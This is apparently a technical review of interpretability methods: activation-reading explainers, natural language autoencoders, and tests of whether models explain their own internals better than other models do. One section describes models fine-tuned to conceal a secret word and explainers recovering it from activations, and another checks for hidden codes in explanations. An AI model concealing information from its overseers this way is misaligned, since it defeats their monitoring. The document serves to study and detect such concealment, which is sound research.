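The score fell from 0.79 to 0.00 because information failed to transfer through the vector. The facts are public, and Ministral answered 85% of the currency questions correctly from text, so the fall doesn't prove that only Llama can interpret Llama. The failure was hard to spot from the output because Ministral still wrote fluent but wrong answers, such as naming Japan as the origin of paella.

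The researchers warn that they may not have trained Ministral adequately, since they reused the settings for Llama, and they don't claim that cross-family explanation is impossible. Ministral's descriptions were reasonably close to the topic on questions like those in its training data. The table is therefore evidence against one trained explainer, but only weak evidence about explainers from a different model family than the subject model.

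### Models that hide a word

Better evidence that explainers can read a subject model's state comes from models trained to hint at a word without saying it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models, one to hint at *moon*, one at *ship* and one at *snow*. The explainers came from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it. These explainers had been trained on the original models and got no further training on the copies.

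Three copies of each base model, each with its own secret word, processed the same prompts, none of which contained the secret words. At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the explanations for Gemma 3 12B mentioned the moon for the *moon* copy, a ship for the *ship* copy, and snow, ice and weather for the *snow* copy. Across the shared text, explanations named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, depending on the base model, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

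The text and the explainer were the same in each comparison, so the different answers must have come from the activations. This contradicts any claim that explanations of this kind only restate the input. But the test was easy, because the fine-tuning trained each copy to keep hinting at a single common word that the explainer already knew. Even so, the explanations for at least three-quarters of the positions never mentioned that word.

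Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 20 words per base model in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's at the same token and gave the difference to the explainer. This removes much of what the text contributes to both activations. The explanations recovered the word for most copies, and the most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the text is the same whatever the user asks.

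They also checked whether an explainer reaches an answer by association. In one experiment they combined the activations of three words, as in *king* − *man* + *woman*, and looked for the fourth word, *queen*, in the explanations. Because an explainer could produce *queen* by association with *woman*, they looked separately at analogies where the activation of the third word alone never led the explainer to the answer. At the most informative position, 77% to 82% of explanations of the combined vector still contained the answer.

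### Shared associations and invented details

The explainers in the hidden-word tests were built from the same base models as their subjects, so each explainer shares many associations with its subject. If the subject's vector weakly encodes the night sky, the explainer may use these associations to produce *moon*. Shared associations can't explain why the same explainer produces *moon* for one copy of the subject and *ship* for another, but they may make the subject's state look more definite than it is.

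Li and colleagues similarly argue that when the explainer and subject in Patchscopes are the same model, inserting an unfinished activation is equivalent to letting the model continue its computation from that layer. In their test, the subject read a description of a PersonaQA character without the name, and the explainer had to supply the name. When both models had learned the shuffled facts, the explainer gave the full name in 15% to 19% of cases, depending on the layer, but it never did when only the subject had learned them. The published table doesn't include a run where only the explainer had learned the facts, so it can't show how much the subject contributed.

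An explanation can also get its topic from the vector and its details from the explainer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one explainer for Qwen2.5 7B. The autoencoder's second model converted each explanation into a vector, which was compared with the original activation. The correct explanation gave a closer match than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than versions of itself with one claim changed, such as *trademark* to *copyright*, only 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result is compatible with guessing. Controls that use an unrelated explanation as the wrong answer can therefore miss errors of detail.

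### Controls for both kinds of explainer

The table shows these tests adapted to feature explanations. Each control changes the explainer's input, and the scorer then grades the new explanation on the original feature.

| Control | Prompted explainer | Activation-reading explainer | What a score close to the normal one would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The usual passages without marks or activation values | A few activating passages and no vector | The text is enough, so the marks or the vector added little |
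| No activation | Random passages with random marks | The usual prompt with no vector inserted | The test rewards the explainer's default guesses |
| Wrong vector | Passages from another feature | Another feature's vector | The explanations are too general, or the two features are alike |
| Mixture | Half the passages from another feature | The average of two features' vectors | The explainer can still detect the original feature in mixed evidence |

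*Text only* is an imperfect control for either kind of explainer, because the subject's activations determined which passages to show. Comparing against it measures what the marks or the vector add to that choice of passages. If an activation-reading explainer scores 0.70 from the vector and 0.75 from a few passages, the vector may still be useful when no passages are available, but these scores are not evidence that the vector conveys anything the passages lack.

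For an explainer that sees only a vector, the *wrong vector* control produces the same text as the shuffled explanations described earlier. The *random vector* control measures how often the explainer gives a confident, specific description of a randomly chosen direction, which will usually have no short, correct description. The random vector needs the same length as the real ones because some explainers are sensitive to length. If explainer A describes 80% of random vectors as specific concepts and B describes only 20%, the detail in A's explanations of real vectors deserves less trust, even if the two explainers' average scores are equal.

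The *mixture* also requires reading the explanations. Suppose half the passages have marks on currencies and half on musical instruments. It is good to answer "currencies and musical instruments" or to say that there are two patterns, but "objects of cultural value" is an invented theme. An explainer that always forces one theme on its evidence will describe polysemantic neurons badly.

The most informative control uses facts that only one model knows. For example, a researcher could train the subject on text in which an invented word, "velm", is a currency, and then look for a feature that responds to it. The explainer should get credit for "a unit of money", since it can't know the word itself. A prompted explainer should see only passages that don't reveal the meaning, such as "He asked about the «velm»". It should then fail, and a correct answer would mean that the passages had leaked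 the meaning.

For an activation-reading explainer, the full test has four runs. Write K(s,e) for the share of correct answers, where s is 1 if the subject has learned the facts and 0 if not, and e is the same for the explainer. Then:

information read from the subject = K(1,0) − K(0,0)

information supplied by the explainer = K(0,1) − K(0,0)

Suppose K(0,0) is 0.05, K(1,0) is 0.25, K(0,1) is 0.40 and K(1,1) is 0.55. Compared with K(0,0), K is 0.20 higher when only the subject knows the facts and 0.35 higher when only the explainer does. A study that tested only the case where both models know the facts would report 0.55, which would not show how much came from the subject. In that case, the explainer that knows more about the world may outscore another that extracts more information from the vector.

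## Testing whether a model explains itself better than another model does

The *privileged access hypothesis* holds that a model trained to explain its own internals will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain those same internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, lists it among the field's core hypotheses. Li and colleagues ran the main test on features in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained five models, one of them a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to explain features of Llama 3.1 8B.

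"Privileged" means something different here than in the PersonaQA tests. Every explainer receives the feature's vector, so none has information that the others lack. The hypothesis is that a copy of the subject model decodes the vector better than other explainers do. Training changes the copy's weights while the subject stays fixed, so the trained explainer is no longer the same model as the subject.

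### Training the explainers

The features came from Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The team used Neuronpedia's descriptions as labels. In principle, the correct label is the explanation with the highest simulation score, but nobody can search through every possible explanation. The team held out 50 features from each of 31 layers for testing, 1,550 in all.

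The team inserted each vector into the explainer's prompt as described in the first section. This worked less well for vectors from components of the subject other than the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The team suspects that vectors must come from the subject's residual stream because they are inserted into the explainer's residual stream.

A foreign explainer receives Πv, where v is the subject's vector and Π is a learned matrix called a *projection*. The projection can translate between different coordinates as well as different vector sizes. Each layer of the subject has its own matrix. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose vectors have 8,192 numbers compared with the subject's 4,096, each matrix contains about 34 million numbers. The matrices started out either random or *pre-trained*. To pre-train them, the team first ran both models on the same web text and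 trained each matrix to bring the subject's activations as close as possible to the explainer's.

The explainer and its projection then train together to reproduce the labels. For a label with tokens e₁, e₂, … and a vector from layer ℓ, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(eᵢ | e₁ … eᵢ₋₁, Πv, ℓ)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the next token of the label. Suppose the label is "names of currencies" and the explainer gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. The equally good answer "currency names" earns no credit, so the explainers learn Neuronpedia's phrasing along with its content.

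### Scores and baselines

The *judge score* measures how similar an explanation is to the Neuronpedia label. GPT-4.1 mini rates each explanation on a five-step scale, and the paper reports the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. To check the ratings, a person compared 100 pairs of explanations, agreeing with the judge's preference on 64 and having the opposite preference on 3. The other 33 were near agreements, where either the person or the judge, but not both, rated the two explanations equal.

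The *simulator score* is a simulation score multiplied by 100. It needs no reference label, so the team could also use it on two kinds of vector not used in training. *Full activations* are the subject model's whole residual vectors at tokens of web text. *Activation differences* come from subtracting the activations on one sentence from those on another, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

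There are three baselines. The first, the nearest-neighbour method, finds the training feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the new vector and copies its label. The second is SelfIE, the untrained method from the first section. The third gives Neuronpedia's labels to the simulator.

| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations, simulator | Differences, simulator |
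|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
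| SelfIE (untrained Llama 3.1 8B) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The standard errors are at most 1 point. Llama 3.1 8B leads Qwen by 4.5 points on the simulator score for features and by 28.6 points on full activations. It also beats the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on every measure when the 70B model's projection starts out random. Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves explanations.

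### The same model or similar activations

The main difficulty for that conclusion is that Llama 3 8B explains the subject's features as well as the subject's own copy does. Llama 3 8B is a different model from the subject, with the same architecture and very similar training. Its four scores are all within a point of the copy's, two above and two below. If being the same model mattered in itself, Llama 3 8B should have scored lower than the copy.

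The results for a second subject, Gemma 2 9B, suggest the same. A copy of the subject reached a judge score of 43.5 as the explainer, while the instruction-tuned version reached 57.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5, barely above the nearest-neighbour method. Using an explainer from the subject's model family helped a great deal, but matching the subject exactly helped less than instruction tuning.

Li and colleagues themselves attribute much of the pattern to similar activations. For one of their measures, they run both models on the text that most activates a feature and correlate the feature's strength in the two:

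similarity = average of corr(⟨h_explainer, v⟩, ⟨h_subject, v⟩)

Here h is a model's activation at a token, v is the feature's direction, and ⟨ ⟩ is the dot product. The similarity is 94% for Llama 3 8B, 89% for the Instruct model, 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen. Explanation scores mostly follow the same order.

The similarity measure captures shared coordinates, so Qwen's 0.1% similarity to Llama doesn't mean that the two models represent different things. Applying the same random rotation to all of Llama's vectors would preserve their information exactly but reduce their similarity to the originals to almost zero. Qwen's judge score of 70.3 shows that it could learn to interpret most of Llama's features without sharing Llama's coordinates.

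The effect of pre-training the projection supports the same conclusion. It raised the 70B model's simulator score on features from 39.5 to 45.2, level with the subject's own copy. The judge score rose from 63.9 to 74.1, about 2 points below the copy's. Since the 70B model itself stayed the same, its original deficit on features came mostly from how the projection translated them.

On full activations, the same change raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8, still 16 points behind the subject's copy. The remaining gap is the experiment's best evidence for something beyond translation, but it has other possible explanations. The 70B model and its projection were trained with LoRA, which adds only a restricted correction to each matrix, so a projection that starts random may stay mostly random. LoRA did not hurt the subject's own copy, but that copy had no projection to learn. The explainers also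 trained only on SAE directions, and a projection that works for those may fail on full activations.

The baselines support this last possibility. On full activations, nearest neighbour, which copies an old label, scored 38.9 and untrained SelfIE scored 43.3. Both beat the trained 70B and Qwen explainers, which probably failed to apply what they had learned to a new kind of vector. Llama 3 8B scored 49.3 on the same vectors, so a model can explain them without being the subject.

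Qwen had no pre-trained projection, so its result of 21.1 may also understate how well it could do. The paper lists Qwen among the models that need a projection because of their size, although the appendix gives both Qwen and Llama a vector size of 4,096.

### What the lead says about self-knowledge

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's advantage in explaining its own features follows from the architecture. A model always computes in its own coordinates, while any other model needs an extra alignment step. They see no need to assume that the model has a separate process for inspecting itself.

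They also discuss a stricter criterion from Siyuan Song and colleagues, under which a model shows introspection only if its reports are more reliable than those from any process a third party could run with the same compute or less. Llama 3 8B has the same architecture as the subject, so it takes the same compute to run, and it does equally well. By this criterion, the feature results don't demonstrate introspection. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Llama 3 8B is similar enough to the subject to share whatever self-knowledge the subject has, but then the advantage would come from similarity.

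A simple experiment could test whether the subject's own copy outscores Qwen because it shares the subject's coordinates. A researcher would apply a random rotation, which destroys no information, to the subject's vectors before giving them to the copy. The copy would then have to learn a projection, as Qwen did. If its score fell to about Qwen's level, its lead came from the shared coordinates. If it stayed well ahead, other causes would also be contributing.

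### Learning from fewer labels

A model's lead in explaining its own features is largest when labels are scarce. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, and gave the nearest-neighbour method the same features. The table shows the share of its final score that each method reached with this much data.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Nearest neighbour |
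|---|---|---|---|
| Features, judge | 71% | 35% | 55% |
| Features, simulator | 80% | 24% | 56% |
| Full activations, simulator | 89% | 46% | 55% |
| Differences, simulator | 81% | 66% | 75% |

With 0.8% of the labels, Llama's simulator score on features was about 36 and Qwen's was about 10. Llama's score was slightly higher than the nearest-neighbour method's score of 33.7 with all of the labels.

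This is a practical reason to use the subject's own copy when labels cost money. It adds little evidence for self-knowledge, because Qwen has to learn a projection of nearly 17 million numbers per layer from the same few labels, while Llama has no projection to learn. The paper has no such curve for the sibling model, Llama 3 8B. If Llama 3 8B learned as fast as the subject's copy, shared coordinates would be enough to explain the result.

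### How the labels and the simulator affect the scores

The trained copy's explanations score 45.1 with the simulator, while the labels it learned from score 43.3. A trained explainer can outscore its training labels if the errors in those labels are inconsistent, since training on many features averages them out. For instance, one feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label describes it as technical terms related to computation, while the trained explainer correctly describes it as phrases that express comparison or contrast.

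The judge marks that correction as a mistake. When the team examined 100 explanations that the judge scored 0, they attributed only about 27 of the scores to the explainer. In 43 or 44 cases the original label was noisy or wrong, in 11 the judge made an error, and in 18 the feature was active too rarely for anyone to describe it well. An explainer with real insight into the subject would correct more bad labels and could lose points for doing so.

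The two scores disagree about the Llama models. The Instruct version has the highest judge score in the table, 0.9 points above the subject's copy, but its simulator score is 2.4 points lower than the copy's. It may be better at reproducing the labels and worse at predicting what the features do. A claim about privileged access should be based on the simulator score, which at least compares the explanation with the subject's activations.

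The team also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia's labels, so it has learned the same phrasing as every trained explainer, but not SelfIE's. This probably exaggerates the benefit of training. The effect on the own-model comparison should be smaller, since Llama and Qwen were both trained on the same labels, but Qwen reproduces them less closely, so its wording may lower its simulator score somewhat. Paraphrasing every explanation, or scoring them with a second simulator that wasn't trained on Neuronpedia's labels, would show how much wording affects the scores.

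The crossed design is also incomplete for feature descriptions. Qwen explained Llama's features and Llama explained Gemma's, but Gemma did not explain Llama's and no model explained Qwen's. The own-model advantage therefore can't be calculated, and part of Llama's lead over Qwen on Llama's features could come from a general difference in skill.

### Reversing the subjects

Li and colleagues did complete the crossed design for two other tasks, with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each explaining both models.

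The first is *activation patching*. The researchers give the subject "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers. They then replace its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes. They give the explainer the sentence, the location of the change and the inserted vector. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what the answer is.

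The second is *input ablation*. The subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to say whether removing the hint would change the subject's answer, and what the subject would answer without it.

An exact match requires correctly predicting whether the answer changes and correctly naming the answer. The table also gives a separate score for each part, with F1 used for the first. The last column is the contrast from the second section, which is half the sum of the two leads.

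| Task and score | Qwen's lead on Qwen | Llama's lead on Llama | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, exact match | 64.0 − 54.1 = 9.9 | 48.6 − 41.7 = 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Patching, whether it changes | 80.2 − 73.9 = 6.3 | 77.5 − 75.1 = 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Patching, naming the answer | 71.0 − 65.4 = 5.6 | 54.6 − 47.6 = 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Ablation, exact match | 83.4 − 58.1 = 25.3 | 63.8 − 56.7 = 7.1 | 16.2 |
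| Ablation, whether it changes | 87.0 − 70.5 = 16.5 | 74.2 − 71.3 = 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Ablation, naming the answer | 90.6 − 71.6 = 19.0 | 75.3 − 67.8 = 7.5 | 13.3 |

In every row, each model explains itself better than another model does, so neither general skill nor easy test items can account for the whole pattern. Training is still necessary, because without it Qwen's exact-match scores when explaining itself were 5.0 for patching and 8.9 for ablation.

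The ablation average of 16.2 combines two different tests. Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", while Llama's was that the answer to a previous, unrelated question was B. The team chose the wording separately for each subject to get enough changed and unchanged answers, but removing the hint changed 67% of Qwen's answers and only 37% of Llama's. The contrast cancels a difference in difficulty only if that difference affects both explainers equally. The leads were 25.3 and 7.1, so it is better to report both than to rely on their average.

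In input ablation, the advantage could come from the explainer answering the question itself. It receives only the question and the hint, with no activation. A copy of Qwen can work out an answer without stating it, and that answer will tend to match Qwen's, even when Qwen is wrong. Singh and colleagues call this *self-simulation*. They count it as privileged access because an outsider can't recover Qwen's answer from the prompt, but it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own internals.

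Self-simulation may also contribute to the patching result. The team retrained each model to explain itself without the inserted vector. Qwen's exact-match score on itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Both still outscored the foreign explainer that had the vector, by 5.8 and 3.5 points respectively. The team did not test the foreign explainers without the vector. If losing it would not have helped them, the average own-model advantage without the vector is at least ½ × (5.8 + 3.5) ≈ 4.7 points, more than half of the 8.4-point advantage with it.

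The study's clearest own-model advantages come largely from tasks where predicting the subject's answer is useful. A prompt to describe a feature contains no question for a copy of the subject to answer as the subject would, so the 8.4 and 16.2 are not estimates of the own-model advantage for feature explanations.

### Swapping explanations of behaviour

Evidence from a neighbouring field concerns models' explanations of their answers, with no features or vectors involved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a model to make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would judge a similar patient who differed in at most two respects. The predictor did this with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that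 the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. These figures are shares of the possible improvement in the predictor's accuracy, so the effect on accuracy itself is smaller. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, a lead of 3 points adds 0.9 points of accuracy.

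In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's education and length of service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

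This design limits what the result can tell us about comparing explainers, because the foreign model was asked to explain its own answer rather than the other model's. The result shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but not that an outsider who studied the first model's behaviour would explain it less well.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it. They collected unexpected behaviours and tested which changes to the prompt affected them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters *max* and *min* to *a* and *b*. They then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict the effects of such changes, each on data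 about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

This conflicts with the input-ablation result from almost the same pair of models. One possible reason is that the behaviours differ in length. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which a model can work out while reading the prompt. A model can't write out a long explanation of some code under a changed prompt before answering yes or no, so self-simulation would help it little.

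A model's advantage in explaining itself may also depend on the subject matter. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a simple classifier can predict a model's correctness better from the model's own activations than from another model's. On questions where the models disagree, the model's own activations were better predictors for factual tasks but not for mathematical reasoning. The advantage appeared only after the early layers, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact from memory. A test of feature explanations could check for a similar difference by reporting the own-model advantage separately for features that track particular facts and features that track grammar or punctuation.

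## Using an explainer trained on a different model

Even if a model has some advantage in explaining itself, using an explainer trained on a different model could save compute. Most activation-reading explainers read only one layer of one model, and training them takes a lot of compute. The main training stage of one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. If researchers could convert vectors from other models into Gemma's coordinates, they could reuse that explainer instead of training a new one each time.

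### Natural language autoencoders

The Gemma explainer is half of a *natural language autoencoder*, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method uses three copies of a model. The first is the subject, which stays fixed. The second, the *verbalizer*, receives one of the subject's activations in place of a token and describes it in up to about 500 tokens of text. The third, the *reconstructor*, predicts the activation from that text alone.

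The reconstructor is a model copy that keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The map is necessary because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the copy's activation comes from reading the description rather than the original text.

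For each activation h, the verbalizer tries several descriptions, and training rewards those that bring the reconstruction ĥ closer to h. The quality measure is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always answering with h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Untrained copies write nonsense about an inserted activation, so the team first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the source text. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reward stage raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

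### What a good reconstruction establishes

A high FVE means that this particular reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text. A person might not get the same information from the text, and the text might not be true. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions often made false claims about the source text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

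One reason may be that a false detail can still convey the right topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, but less than deleting true ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a single description were false. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that it reads the descriptions for their themes and looks for independent evidence before trusting them.

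Chalnev independently developed a similar method and used descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates, succeeding 95.7% of the time. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers were better than the verbalizer at classifying the same activations.

FVE is also a poor way to compare explainers for different models. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The measure also depends on how much a model's activations vary. If all vectors have length 1, FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c)/(1 − ‖h̄‖²), where c is the average cosine similarity between h and ĥ, and h̄ is the mean activation. With c = 0.9, the FVE is 0.78 when h̄ has length 0.3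 but only 0.44 when it has length 0.8.

### Carrying a vector into another model's space

Researchers can fit a map between two models, like the pre-trained projection described earlier, on text that both have processed. Each passage gives a pair of activations, x from the subject and y from the explainer's base model. A *linear map* predicts y as Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a constant vector. With few pairs and long vectors, W can fit the training pairs by accident, so *ridge regression* adds a penalty for large entries:

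minimise Σ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

A *rotation* is stricter because W must preserve all lengths and angles. This leaves less room for accidental fits, but a rotation can't correct for a direction that is strong in one model and weak in the other. A *trained adapter* is a network that learns the conversion by gradient descent. It can be a single matrix or have hundreds of millions of parameters, and it can learn either to match activations or to make the explainer produce the right text.

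The constant b doesn't matter for an SAE feature, because the feature's direction v represents a change in an activation:

[W(x + v) + b] − [Wx + b] = Wv

Meng and colleagues used this formula for their conversions between Gemma models. These models divide text into the same tokens, so the team could pair activations token by token. Pairing activations from models with different tokenizers requires larger units, such as sentences.

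Meng and colleagues used the cosine similarity between converted and true activations only as a diagnostic. They chose which version of each map to keep by how well its explanations agreed with the labels of 200 features. This was sensible because a map that minimises average error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can have a low overall error and still misplace the direction of a rare feature.

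The length of the converted vector matters too. Meng and colleagues scale each inserted direction relative to the activations around it. Strengths from 0.1 to 1 gave similar results, but reducing the strength from 0.2 to 0.01 lowered agreement with the labels from 52.3% to 18.9%. Ridge regression tends to shrink vectors, so a good map could score poorly if its outputs aren't rescaled.

A map may be unnecessary if the new subject is a fine-tuned copy of the original. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders to lightly fine-tuned copies of four models, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest.

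### One explainer for several model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes the most thorough test of trained adapters across model families. Each subject model and layer gets its own adapter, which turns one activation into a series of vectors that the explainer reads as if they were tokens. Training has two stages:

1. The explainer stays fixed while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text behind the activation. This stage uses 469,000 texts of up to 64 tokens.
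2. The adapter and a LoRA correction to the explainer train together on 951,000 questions and answers about such texts, such as "What was this person's profession?"

One variant reduces training by reusing the LoRA correction from one subject model and training only a new adapter for the next. The table shows results on 1,500 questions about activations from Llama 3.1 8B. ROUGE-L measures the word sequences shared by an answer and the reference, and BERTScore measures their similarity in meaning. LatentQA is an earlier method that trains a model to answer questions about its own activations.

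| Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 4B, new adapter only | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LatentQA | 0.285 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Patchscopes | 0.071 | −0.147 |

Llama scores 0.012 higher than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen on ROUGE-L (95% interval 0.002 to 0.022) and 0.010 higher on BERTScore, where the interval reaches zero. Llama is also twice as large as that Qwen, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scores higher than Llama on both measures. When Gemma 3 4B was the subject, Gemma and Qwen did not clearly differ as explainers.

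With a large adapter and enough training, an explainer from another model family can do about as well as the subject model. Ministral's near-total failure on Llama's activations, described earlier, is therefore not typical of such explainers. The study can't show whether models are better at explaining their own activations, because it didn't have Llama explain Qwen's activations.

In tests with parts of the system removed, the base explainer did badly without an activation, especially on questions of fact, and a randomly initialised adapter did not help. The LoRA correction without the adapter did much better on classification questions, such as the sentiment of a review, but remained weak on facts and summaries. It had evidently learned what answers to classification questions usually look like. A comparison that used only these questions could therefore make a foreign explainer appear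 to read activations when it was mostly guessing well.

The explainer's answers were less reliable about details than about topics. Two judging models compared the answers to 50 factual questions with the source text. They rated 64% to 70% of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details. For example, one source reported that Syria had moved its security forces within Lebanon, but the explainer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. The ROUGE-L and BERTScore values listed with the ratings for factual questions are the same as those for Qwen3 4B explaining itself, so this loss of detail probably doesn't come from using a different model as the explainer.

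The method also saves computing time. Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen to explain a 12-billion-parameter model took 2.7 GPU-hours per pass through the data in the first stage and 11.6 in the second. Training the larger model to explain itself took 7.1 and 26.5 GPU-hours per pass, respectively.

These results don't transfer directly to SAE features, because a feature's direction isn't tied to one text. The questions are about short texts, and the first stage trains the system to recover those texts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* similarly found that, on activations from larger models, a small Qwen model trained to recover text outperformed explainers matched to the subject. Both studies are good evidence that a different model can recover text that the subject has processed.

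### From Qwen features to Gemma explanations

A small experiment posted to an online forum in June 2026 tested features. It relied on an earlier finding by Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, that a verbalizer trained on whole activations can also describe an SAE direction. The author took 45 features from layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, chosen to cover varied subjects such as war, music, cooking and medicine. Qwen's verbalizer explained each feature's direction, giving a *native explanation*. The author then mapped the same directions into layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, and Gemma's verbalizer explained them there.

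The map was a ridge regression with λ = 100. The author averaged each model's activations over each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and held out 20% of the sentences for testing. On the held-out sentences, the mapped Qwen vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's. The author also tried a rotation. The resulting explanations still looked good, but they were much less similar to the native ones.

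In a second version, the author mixed each mapped direction with a *background vector*, the average of Gemma's last-token activations over 100 sentences in several languages. This was meant to make the direction more like the whole activations the verbalizer was trained on. Without the background, Gemma's verbalizer often described the final token as "e.g.", regardless of the feature.

An encoder network turned every explanation into a vector so that the author could compare explanations by cosine similarity. Verbalizers write in a fixed format, which makes all their explanations somewhat alike, so the main measure subtracts that general resemblance. Let gᵢ be Gemma's explanation of feature i and nᵢ the native one. With N features,

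liftᵢ = sim(gᵢ, nᵢ) − average of sim(gᵢ, nⱼ) over the N − 1 other features j

If Gemma's explanation of a food feature has a similarity of 0.60 to the native explanation of that feature and an average similarity of 0.40 to the other 44 native explanations, the explanation's lift is 0.20. A lift of 0 means that Gemma's explanation fits its own feature no better than the others.

The average lift was 0.163 for the plain mapped directions (95% interval 0.118 to 0.207) and 0.209 with the background vector (0.161 to 0.257). The post's summary instead describes the 0.209 as a gain over explanations of random directions. That would be a different test, because beating a random direction requires only that the explanation resemble a real feature's. The definition of lift above comes from the post's description of its method and is probably the one used to calculate the numbers.

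The result is evidence that some meaning survives the transfer. Neuronpedia labels one feature "food and recipes", while Gemma's verbalizer described it as being about preparing mushrooms. That explanation can still have a high lift, because mushrooms are much closer to food than to war or music. It would even count as agreement under the judging prompt that Meng and colleagues used, which accepts an explanation that covers only part of the reference.

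The choice of features also helps. With 45 features about food, an explanation that conveyed only the general topic would have a lift near 0. Random features would be even harder to explain. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. The strongest examples showed a coherent pattern for only 45 of the 200, and Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of those.

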